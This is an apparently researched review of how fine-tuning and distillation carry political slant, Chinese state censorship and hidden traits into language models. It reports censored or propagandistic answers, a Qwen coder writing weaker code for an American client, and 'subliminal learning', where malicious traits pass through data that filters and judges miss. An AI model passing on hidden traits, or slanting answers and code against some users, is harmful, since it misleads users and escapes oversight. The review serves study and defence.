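The slanted datasets moved the model's answers in opposite directions on the same questions, which a general loss of coherence could not cause. Accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of GPT-4.1's 94.6%. Answers to 46 control questions about hobbies and practical skills barely changed. The pattern also held when the model chose between a left-wing and a right-wing option, so the judge model's political bias didn't cause it. The error bars cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

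The model seems to have learned to associate a style of economics with a political side. Part of that association is surprisingly shallow, since it extends to literal left and right. When asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, models trained on left-wing economics chose "right" less often than GPT-4.1 did, while those trained on right-wing economics chose it slightly more often. Their choices between port and starboard split similarly, but their choices between east and west didn't change.

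Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on balanced economics answers moved it slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics has more right-wing implications than the model's usual answers. But the shift mostly disappeared when they put the same content in a chat assistant's style, so the academic tone probably caused much of it. Perhaps some of the left lean in political tests is part of the assistant's usual style, and training on data in another style weakens both.

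A replication on Google's Gemma 3 12B fits this idea. The judge model's scores for Gemma shifted by −0.04 after fine-tuning on right-wing economics, −0.06 after balanced economics and −0.03 after accurate answers about food safety. A researcher could not have distinguished the slanted dataset from the neutral ones by these scores. The difference did appear when Gemma had to choose between two options. Its share of left-wing choices fell from 39% to 21% with right-wing economics and to 32% with balanced economics.

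Mixing in ordinary data reduced the political shift, though not equally on both sides. When Graham and colleagues added 200 examples about programming and everyday tasks to each slanted set, the average shift fell to −0.02 for right-wing economics but only to +0.10 for left-wing economics. They think GPT-4.1's existing left lean made the rightward change easier to undo. If so, the starting model's bias affects both a custom model's initial leaning and how well it retains what it learns in fine-tuning.

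### Country music and sports teams

Data about personal taste can have the same effect as data about economics. Graham and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about music. One set of answers favored pop, indie and hip-hop, and the other favored country, with praise for "real songs with real instruments" and disapproval of filthy lyrics. The next table gives these models' scores on two tests. The first score is a model's similarity to Democrats minus its similarity to Republicans on 1,506 questions from American opinion surveys. The second is the percentage of answers that a judge model rated extreme when each of eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", was asked 20 times.

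| Model | Closer to Democrats (+) or Republicans (−) | Extreme answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.047 | 0% |
| Balanced economics | +0.034 | 0% |
| Left-wing economics | +0.072 | 1% |
| Right-wing economics | +0.008 | 28% |
| Pop and hip-hop | +0.076 | 6% |
| Country music | −0.058 | 51% |

The answers about country music moved the model further towards Republicans than the right-wing answers about economics did. The researchers wrote both sets to suggest a person with particular politics, so the slant was not accidental. Answers in the voice of a snobbish lover of classical music had weaker political cues and a less consistent effect. They moved the model right on relationships but left on the environment, and its overall average barely changed.

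Fine-tuning on favourite sports teams gave an even less orderly result. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South (99 examples) and another to name teams from coastal states (98 examples). Terry expected the first model to become more conservative and the second more liberal. The test had nine questions about subjects such as abortion, gun rights and the two main parties, each answered with a number from 0 to 9.

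Before fine-tuning, the model gave the same number over 95% of the time on eight of the nine questions. Afterwards, both fine-tuned versions gave a wide range of answers, and on some questions the centre moved by several points. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 almost every time, while the fine-tuned versions sometimes answered 1. But the two versions resembled each other, and neither moved consistently left or right. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

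There is a serious possibility that the models lost coherence here. When Terry asked them to explain their most unusual answers, some of the explanations contradicted the numerical answer, and one was about taco ingredients. Terry also suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions in the first place, since the starting model often said that, as an AI, it had none. The experiment had no control dataset of preferences unrelated to region, such as favourite colours, so it can't show whether sports contributed to the change.

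Another possible explanation is the design of the data. Every example used the same question, "What's your favorite sports team?", and nearly every answer was different. A model learns this data best by spreading its probability over about a hundred answers, and it may then have done the same with the numbers from 0 to 9. That would produce scattered opinions even if the model had learned no association between sports and politics. It might also explain why the results differed for the music data, where the questions varied and the answers included reasons that suggested a particular kind of person.

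### A score of zero

A model that no longer leans left after fine-tuning is not necessarily neutral. Rozado points out that a score near the centre can come from moderate views on most subjects or from strong views on both sides that cancel out. Incoherent answers can also produce a score near the centre. An average can also hide a loss of variety, as when a model trained on survey data ends up giving only one group's answers.

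The model that Graham and colleagues trained on right-wing economics scored +0.008 on the opinion surveys, almost equally close to Democrats and Republicans and much nearer to zero than GPT-4.1 or the model trained on balanced answers. Yet the judge model classified 70% of its answers to "What do you think about Jewish people?" as extreme, compared with none of GPT-4.1's. A researcher who ran only the surveys would have concluded that fine-tuning had removed the bias.

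## Chinese state censorship in retrained and distilled models

State censorship in Chinese models is a cleaner test case than political leaning, which has no agreed neutral point. Chinese rules require the censorship, so its source is known, and researchers can check a model's answers against the historical record.

A developer can build on a censored model by fine-tuning its weights or by distillation, which trains another model on its outputs. Fine-tuned models have often kept some of the censorship, even after retraining meant to remove it. Distilled models have mostly not inherited it, although one experiment found the opposite.

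### Filters and weights

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites subversion of state power, among other things. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) found no provision in them specifically about publishing model weights. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes keyword filtering and fine-tuning towards "core socialist values", two methods that developers probably use to get a chatbot through state registration.

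A filter outside the model is not included when someone downloads the weights. In AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), researchers asked DeepSeek's chatbot in Spanish whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts. It searched the web, opened five pages and began to summarise them, and then the text vanished from the screen. The model could evidently write the text, so something else in the app probably removed it. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also distinguishes filters, which affect only the provider's own service, from restrictions in the weights, which carry over to every copy and every fine-tuned version.

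DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, has Chinese state censorship in its weights. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three American models raised no safety objection to. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step on these prompts. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock statement of the official Chinese position, for example that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times. It refused to answer the rest.

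DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the same prompts. Naseh and colleagues had picked prompts that R1 censored, so V3 was almost certain to censor fewer of them. Still, a difference this large suggests much of R1's censorship came from its later training.

Models can also pick up official framing from ordinary text, without any training to refuse. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports on a *Nature* study in which researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. Nearly 80% of the time, the retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than those of the baseline model. After training on 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, whereas the baseline model had called the country an autocracy.

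Many custom models could inherit these restrictions. Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of its Qwen models (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count that excludes simple re-uploads and models with five downloads or fewer. By that count, 69% of new derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in February 2026 were based on Qwen and 70% on Chinese models overall, so DeepSeek and all other Chinese developers together accounted for only about one percentage point. A researcher is far more likely to be fine-tuning Qwen than DeepSeek, the subject of the best-known experiments.

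### R1 1776

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove the censorship. The company identified about 300 censored topics and built a multilingual set of 40,000 prompts about them. When Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 their 10,030 English prompts, it censored none of them.

A developer who goes by xlr8harder tested several models with 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as one for an essay about its internet censorship, in English and Chinese. According to a TechCrunch article that Business Ghana reprinted, R1 1776 refused many of the Chinese-language requests.

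The obvious explanation is that the retraining changed R1's behaviour more in English than in Chinese, although the training prompts were multilingual. But some of the refusals may not come from R1's censorship training. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also less willing to answer in Chinese than in English, and xlr8harder suspects that Chinese training text contains little criticism of the government. Translation errors may also have contributed, since Claude translated the requests and xlr8harder could not check the translations. Giving the same Chinese requests to the original R1 and to several non-Chinese models would show how much of the refusal R1 1776 inherited.

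An uncensored answer can also be wrong. Naseh and colleagues phrased prompts in a way that usually got the original R1 to answer, then used two OpenAI models to compare its answers with R1 1776's. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1 more accurate in 58% of comparisons, and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one case, R1 1776 said that the dissident Qin Yongmin had co-written Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy, and GPT-4.1 marked the claim as false. The original R1 evidently still encoded much of the information missing from its censored answers, as Laubrock's results on other kinds of question suggested it would.

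### Refusals and slanted answers in modified Qwen models

In October 2026, two companies published measurements of censorship in modified Qwen models. Interpretic AI used political questions from an academic study in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, and Hirundo wrote 500 questions of its own. In both cases, modifying the weights seemed to remove most of the censorship.

| Company and model | Test | Original | Modified |
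|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI, Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions, in Chinese | 86.7% censored | 3.5% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 500 questions | 46.6% with censorship, bias or propaganda | 4.0% |

Both companies publish the modified models they measured, and Hirundo earns money by evaluating and fixing models for other organisations. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication. On its model page, Interpretic doesn't name the model that judged the answers or say whether a person checked any of them. The company warns that a substantive answer may still be incorrect.

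A test that mainly counts refusals would also miss much of the pro-government bias. Ozerov (2026) tested Chinese and other models in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for Vals AI, a model evaluation company. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, but other recent Chinese models rarely did and often endorsed the government's position instead. Some fine-tuned versions of Qwen leaned towards China less than the original, but the original lean "can still creep out".

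Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that competes with the Chinese developers, tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). It found balanced answers in only 17–41% of cases. In the rest, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

Refusal counts can even rank models' censorship in the wrong order. In *Model Audit*, an update to the *Nature* study, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%, so Google's model would look slightly more censored if judged by refusals alone. But models in this audit often refused because they would not comment on the leaders of other countries.

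Qwen's restrictions also seem to affect models that were never meant to discuss politics. Companies fine-tune Qwen into small "decision models", which judge, for instance, whether an AI system should carry out a request. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) compared requests about China with similar requests about other places. On a 100-point scale, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points more deserving of restriction, and the gap for another Qwen-based model was 23.1 points. It was 5.1 points for Google's decision model and −0.2 for OpenAI's.

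These results matter to researchers because a decision model is much like a text classifier built for a study. However, they come from Hirundo, which was releasing corrected versions of 17 such models. Leybovich concludes that the bias comes from Qwen and not from the companies' own data, because correcting the Qwen part of each model reduced the bias by 46–82%. But a correction can reduce a bias wherever it came from, so this doesn't establish the source. Fine-tuning Qwen and a non-Chinese model on the same decision data would be a better test.

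Hirundo also found a difference in code security. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, Luria (2026) had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service many times, changing only the client named in the instructions. Attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Luria attributes the gap to the model's weights because it was no longer significant in Hirundo's modified version. But in a further comparison, the modified model still wrote less secure code for the American contractor than for a neutral client. The study covered one model and one programming task. Hirundo chose that task because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 in a small trial. The study cannot show whether anyone introduced the gap deliberately.

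### Differences between languages

R1 1776's refusals in Chinese fit a wider pattern. In Ozerov's test, most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for the Chinese models. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally made its answers less favourable to China. The *PNAS Nexus* study also found that every model refused more often in Chinese, although the gap between Chinese and foreign models was larger than the gap between languages.

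Naseh and colleagues selected prompts that R1 censored in English, translated them and gave them to R1 again. It censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% because of how they selected the prompts, so we can't tell from these results whether R1 censors more in English or in Chinese. The lower rates in Korean and Farsi suggest that its censorship is weaker in languages that probably received less attention in training.

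The pattern has exceptions. Willison (2024) describes an early test in which Qwen 2 refused over 80% less often in Chinese than in English, but sometimes answered with nationalist propaganda. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* likewise found that Chinese models deflected more in Chinese, where in English they would refuse. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* reports that when the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative opinion abroad threatens China's security, its answers were more evasive in English than in Chinese or Danish. Switching languages can therefore reduce refusals while increasing slanted answers, or the reverse. A historian who fine-tunes Qwen on Chinese newspapers should test it for both in Chinese, since a good result in English is weak evidence of how it will behave in Chinese.

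### Six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training four Qwen models and two Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Fortune (2025) ran one of the Llama versions on a laptop. The model answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of the Uyghurs, but refused to answer whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad.

The larger test by Naseh and colleagues gave a similar result. Of the 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, the six distilled models each censored about 15 to 30, most of them about Tiananmen Square. The choice of starting model made little difference: the Qwen versions censored 0.26–0.30% of the prompts and the Llama versions 0.15% and 0.25%. These figures show that hardly any of R1's censorship transferred to the models distilled from it, although *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this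 research as evidence that it does transfer.

The test counted only refusals and stock answers, so it may have missed some slant. For example, a student model could have passed even if it reasoned at length about Xinjiang and then played down the camps in its own words.

Distillation passes on censorship when the training data contains it. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on the mixture. The resulting model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan (95.5%). Training with only ten censored answers produced a rate of 82%, and training with ten copies of the same refusal produced 98.5%. The model also began to censor other sensitive subjects, but its mathematics and science scores stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores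 would have missed the change. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples probably contained very few censored answers, which would explain why its six models showed almost no censorship.

### Financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash

In July 2026, CTGT, a San Francisco company, tested distillation with a newer teacher and stricter controls. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an American model with public weights, on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash. They ran the teacher from its downloaded weights so that no provider's filter could affect the results.

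The test had 152 pairs of questions, each with one question about China and a control question about a comparable event elsewhere. When asked about the famine during the Great Leap Forward, DeepSeek cited bad weather and poor management, and declined to give a death toll. When asked about the Soviet famine in Ukraine, it named Stalin, forced collectivisation and three to five million dead. Four judge models from different American laboratories scored every answer for censorship from 0 to 100. Subtracting the control question's score from the China question's score separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects.

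The next table covers the 76 pairs about politics. The self-distilled model is a control that was trained on corrected versions of its own financial reasoning, without a Chinese teacher model.

| Model | Questions about China | Control questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, unchanged | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-distilled | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
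| GPT-OSS-120B, taught by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The model distilled from DeepSeek was no more censored than the unchanged model. The distilled model's answer about the Great Leap Forward covered collectivisation, the People's Communes and inflated grain quotas.

The other 76 pairs concerned politically significant economic events, such as the freezing of deposits at village banks in Henan. Judging from the averages over all 152 pairs, the gap on these questions was about 19 points for DeepSeek and about 7 for all three versions of GPT-OSS, so the student did no worse than its starting model. Since even the unchanged American model had a gap, the paired questions were probably not perfectly matched. Perhaps less information exists in English about a Henan bank than about its counterpart in Cyprus.

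CTGT disclosed when it announced the release that the training data contained nothing sensitive about China. Traits sometimes pass through data on unrelated subjects, and CTGT was looking for that, so the result was not quite as "self evident" as one reader suggested in *Show HN*, the online discussion of the announcement. But the experiment can't show what would happen if the teacher's answers covered history or politics.

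CTGT has a commercial interest in the result because it sells distilled models. However, Semafor reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the ones CTGT ships to customers do not use Chinese models. Semafor also notes that CTGT tested only one pair of teacher and student models.

### Press reports of the opposite result

Two weeks later, *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI* (Staunstrup, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, reported that a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers can inherit its censorship. The article relies on the CTGT experiment, which it cites through Semafor, but CTGT detected no transfer. Semafor had explained that CTGT set out to test whether the student model would inherit censorship, and Staunstrup presented that possibility as the finding. Later in the article, Staunstrup acknowledges only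 that the censorship did not always transfer fully. Osmonbekov's *Fortune* article, published the same day, describes a real effect on American models, but that effect comes from state media in their training text, not from distillation.

Conmy (2026) found the opposite in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, which trained a small Llama base model on answers that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B gave to 20,000 general prompts, similar to those in Olmo 3's instruction data. When asked about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, the Llama model denied about 1% of documented facts before this training and about 35% after it, while Qwen denied about 44%. A classifier flagged only four of the 20,000 training examples as sensitive about China, so removing them made little difference.

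| | CTGT | Conmy |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Starting model | GPT-OSS-120B, a finished chat model | Llama-3.2-3B, a base model |
| Subject of the training data | Financial reasoning | General requests |
| Test | Censorship score, minus the score for similar events elsewhere | Share of documented facts about China that the model denies |
| Result | No transfer detected | Most of the teacher's rate of denial |

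Each difference in design could have contributed. General requests show much more of how a teacher handles facts and opinions than financial calculations do, and Conmy reports that early follow-up work points to political content in the data that isn't about China. GPT-OSS could already answer questions about Xinjiang, and nothing in its finance lessons gave it a reason to change. The Llama base model had no such training and learned from Qwen how to answer questions at all. (Conmy didn't use Qwen's own base model as the student because it was already heavily censored, a warning to anyone who hopes to avoid the problem by fine-tuning the base version.)

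The tests also measure different things. If Conmy's student had become inclined to deny unpleasant claims about any government, it would score badly on a test that asks only about China, but CTGT's subtraction would cancel most of the effect. Nobody has yet trained both starting models on both kinds of data and given them both tests, so the relative importance of these differences is unknown.

Conmy also added 660 prompts about China to the 20,000 general ones. When Qwen answered the added prompts, the student denied 48% of the facts. When Google's Gemma 3, which was more honest on these subjects, answered them instead, the student denied about 5%, even though Qwen had written the rest of the training data.

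## Traits passed on through training data written by another model

Conmy's Llama model learned most of Qwen's denials even though a classifier found almost nothing sensitive in the training data. Many researchers rely on the same kind of check when they have a chat model write, paraphrase or label training examples. They remove anything that looks biased and treat the rest as clean. Research on *subliminal learning* gives another reason to doubt that the remaining data is clean. A model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when people and judge models detect little or no sign of the trait in it.

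### Owls and number sequences

Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and later published it in *Nature*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure that most later studies follow:

1. The researchers give a chat model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that tells it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
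2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining prompts and answers. The student never receives the prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

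*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student models in Cloud and colleagues' experiment chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Harmful traits also transferred. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, students gave more unethical and dangerous answers after training on numbers from a teacher model whose behaviour seemed malicious, although the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

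An outside critic, Merve Hickok, told the magazine that the filtering might have missed meaningful references to the trait. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not tell which trait they came from better than chance. The signal seems to be statistical, but its form varies between models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's answers, the effect in GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply, so the order of the numbers mattered. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher started an answer with each number. Yet 40–92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, a family of small base models, compared with 5–36% in OLMo models.

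The original effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two models share their initial weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's (summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, 2026). The theorem explains why the subject of the data need not matter, but it doesn't predict how much the student's behaviour will change after thousands of steps.

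### Paraphrases and selected examples

Many researchers enlarge small datasets by having a chat model paraphrase their examples. Gisler and colleagues tested whether this passes on the traits of the model writing the paraphrases (the teacher) to the model trained on them (the student), using GPT-4.1 nano for both. They used a system prompt to instruct the teacher to love an animal, then asked it for faithful paraphrases of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A judge model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed words connected with the animal. The researchers trained a control student on paraphrases from the same model without the system prompt.

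Compared with the control, students of the dolphin teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often, and students of the eagle teacher chose eagles 11.1 points more often. The effects for elephants and wolves were under three points, and the 3.6-point effect for owls could have been chance. Paraphrasing leaves a teacher less freedom than inventing numbers, which may be why the owl effect was much smaller than the 48 points Cloud and colleagues found. Gisler and colleagues suggest it may also be because they used only 1,000 different original sentences.

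The content of the sentences made little difference. When the dolphin teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, such as one calling them vicious bullies, its students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than the control did.

A trait can also pass through a model's choice of examples when other people wrote them. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tested a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects pairs of answers from existing preference datasets. For each pair, it calculates

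w = (log-probability of the preferred answer − log-probability of the rejected answer, with the owl prompt) − (the same difference without the owl prompt)

and keeps the pairs with the highest w, those whose recorded preference the owl prompt makes the model favour most. Preference tuning on these pairs gave students a liking for owls. This is a much more deliberate selection than ordinary labelling, so it shows only that labels or selections can carry a trait, not that they usually do.

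### A single direction in the model's activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer the simplest account of how numbers can carry a love of owls. A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, and one can picture each list as a point in space. The owl prompt moves these points, on average, in a particular direction. Blank and colleagues measured two such shifts:

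teacher's direction = average activations with the trait prompt − average with a neutral prompt

student's direction = average activations after fine-tuning − average before it

The two directions became increasingly similar as the student trained. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

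To test whether the direction caused the effect, the researchers kept the trait prompt but removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers. Students trained on those numbers picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing a trained student's own shift along its direction removed over half of the trait.

On this account, moving a model's activations towards "owl" also slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student model trained on those numbers can imitate them by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour owls. The changes to the numbers are mostly specific to one model, so a student built on a different model would get little help in imitating them from shifting its own activations towards "owl".

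A single direction accounts well for simple preferences, but it doesn't capture everything that transfers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to count letters, whose students improved at counting after training on unrelated data. The best single direction raised accuracy from 27.3% to 48.8%, while subliminal learning reached 59.8%.

Blank and colleagues also use the direction to predict which traits will transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction for rabbits or frogs didn't make the model prefer that animal, and neither preference transferred. But Feng and colleagues found strong transfer for both animals in the same model when they used rank-1 LoRA and a higher learning rate. A trait that fails to transfer with one training setup may transfer with another.

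### Is LoRA responsible?

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. In their experiments with 10,000 sequences, transfer was strongest at a middle LoRA rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), weaker above and below it, and absent with full fine-tuning. If this result held generally, a researcher could avoid the transfer by training every weight.

Feng and colleagues attribute the weak transfer at low LoRA ranks to the learning rate, which Nief and colleagues had kept the same for all ranks even though low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the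 preference strongly, so LoRA is not necessary for transfer, though it greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

The same difference in data may explain why two studies disagree about whether transfer depends on the training algorithm. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer needs an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, as Adam does. Feng and colleagues produced transfer without such an optimiser when they trained on 100,000 different sequences, but not when they repeated 10,000 sequences 30 times.

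Feng and colleagues think that a tightly constrained student can't easily memorise thousands of separate sequences, so it learns the simple tendency behind them. More unique examples have a similar effect because they make memorising harder. LoRA made the model more likely to pick up a trait from its training data here, which is a problem for anyone who chooses it to keep a model close to its starting point.

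The 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result, because Feng and colleagues reported the result at the learning rate that produced the most transfer. Most researchers would choose the rate that gives the best predictions on held-out examples. At that rate, the preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly did.

The system prompt also affects whether a trait appears. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers written by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student named wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with that prompt, 13.0% without a system prompt, and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. The test may explain part of the drop, since Feng and colleagues found that many students answer "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mention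 their teacher's animal in everyday answers. Either way, a researcher who fine-tunes with one system prompt and tests with another could miss a trait that appears when the model is used.

### Related traits

A student may change most on something other than its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, had teachers favour each of 30 colours, 30 cities or 30 animals, and measured the change in every possible answer as the average of

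log(probability after fine-tuning / probability before)

In one case, training on data from a teacher that favoured emerald raised the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Across all settings, some other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer in 678 of 900 cases. With 30 candidate answers, random changes would produce about 870 such cases, so the preferred answer did have an advantage. But the gains were concentrated among similar answers, such as colours of the same hue.

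This measure may also explain a disagreement about Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it when they counted the animals it named, while Zhao and Zhong found the same clusters of related traits in it as in other models. A rise in probability from 0.1% to 1% is large on a logarithmic scale but barely changes a count.

A student model can absorb a subject from its teacher without absorbing the teacher's opinion of it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compared teachers prompted to love the colour crimson with teachers prompted to hate it. Training on numbers generated by either teacher moved the student's internal representations of unrelated images towards crimson by a similar amount. But students of the crimson-loving teachers named crimson as their favourite colour in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of the crimson-hating teachers. If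 social attitudes behave in the same way, a test that measures only the attitude in the teacher's prompt could miss part of the change in the student.

### Teachers and students built on different models

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between different models. Tang and colleagues show that it occurs but is usually much weaker. They trained many Pythia students on numbers and counted those that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column covers only these successful students, so it overstates the typical effect.

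| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Larger chat models show a similar gap. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent. Before training, the Llama model had named cats in none of 1,000 answers, so the training did have a small effect on it.

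*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) notes that traits transfer across models more easily when the teacher answers a broad range of requests. It cites an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which teacher models with a preference, such as a fondness for Catholicism, answered ordinary instructions. A judge model that knew the target preference removed every answer in which it detected a hint of it, but students from other model families still acquired the preference.

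The Catholicism data probably influences students through a different process from the number data. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 answers in the Catholicism data contained a suggestive word such as "grace" or "reverence". A newer judge model rejected about half of a sample of those answers, but only 2% of the others. Students trained on new data filtered by this judge named Catholicism about half as often, though that comparison rests on one run. Meaningful words can influence any model that understands them, whereas the patterns in the numbers mostly affect copies of the teacher.

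Tang and colleagues found that sharing a model gave no consistent advantage in one setting, where students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from finished text. Those probabilities include the animal's name even when the name never appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names removed almost all the transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

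### Checking a research dataset

Removing biased words from synthetic data is still worthwhile, but it doesn't prove that the data is clean. The experiments with animal preferences also don't show that ordinary synthetic data is badly contaminated. Their teacher models were deliberately given a strong preference that the student lacked. A chat model's usual political or social leanings may be weaker, and they may affect its wording differently.

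A student that starts as a copy of the teacher already has the teacher's ordinary leanings, so training on the teacher's output adds little, although it may reinforce them. The hidden channel matters more when the two share a starting model but behave differently, as when a chat model writes data for its own base model. This is also the case when a researcher tells a chat model to write as a committed nationalist, deletes the openly political passages and fine-tunes a fresh copy on what remains, a setup very close to the owl experiment.

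Using a teacher from a different model family makes hidden transfer much weaker, but it exposes the student to new leanings. The student can pick these up from the visible content, as happened with Qwen's denials in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*. That study is especially relevant because nobody planted its teachers' traits for the experiment, including the tendency of Google's Gemma 3 27B to express negative emotion. A shared brand name also doesn't reliably show that two models are copies. Pythia models of different sizes can't share initial weights, and transfer between them was weak.

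Two new methods search a dataset for hidden traits. Hu and colleagues look for the system prompt that makes the data most probable, and their method identified the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 trials. It could do this even when the student had learned nothing from the dataset, so a positive result suggests a risk of transfer but doesn't prove it. The method also assumes that something like a hidden prompt shaped the data, which may not be true of a chat model's usual leanings. Egan and colleagues fine-tune one model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a change that recurs across the resulting models. Their method doesn't require knowing the trait in advance, but it always returns some direction, and a person has to work out whether that direction represents a bias.

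A researcher has to test the custom model itself to learn how much an ordinary bias affects it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, varied the proportion of model-written examples in the training data and found that inherited bias harmed performance on tasks directly related to it. A researcher can run a similar comparison by fine-tuning the same starting model separately on examples written by humans, by a model from its own family and by a model from another family, keeping the requests and settings the same. The tests should include the system prompt used in training, open questions and questions that call for one-word answers.

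## Prompting and document retrieval around an unchanged model

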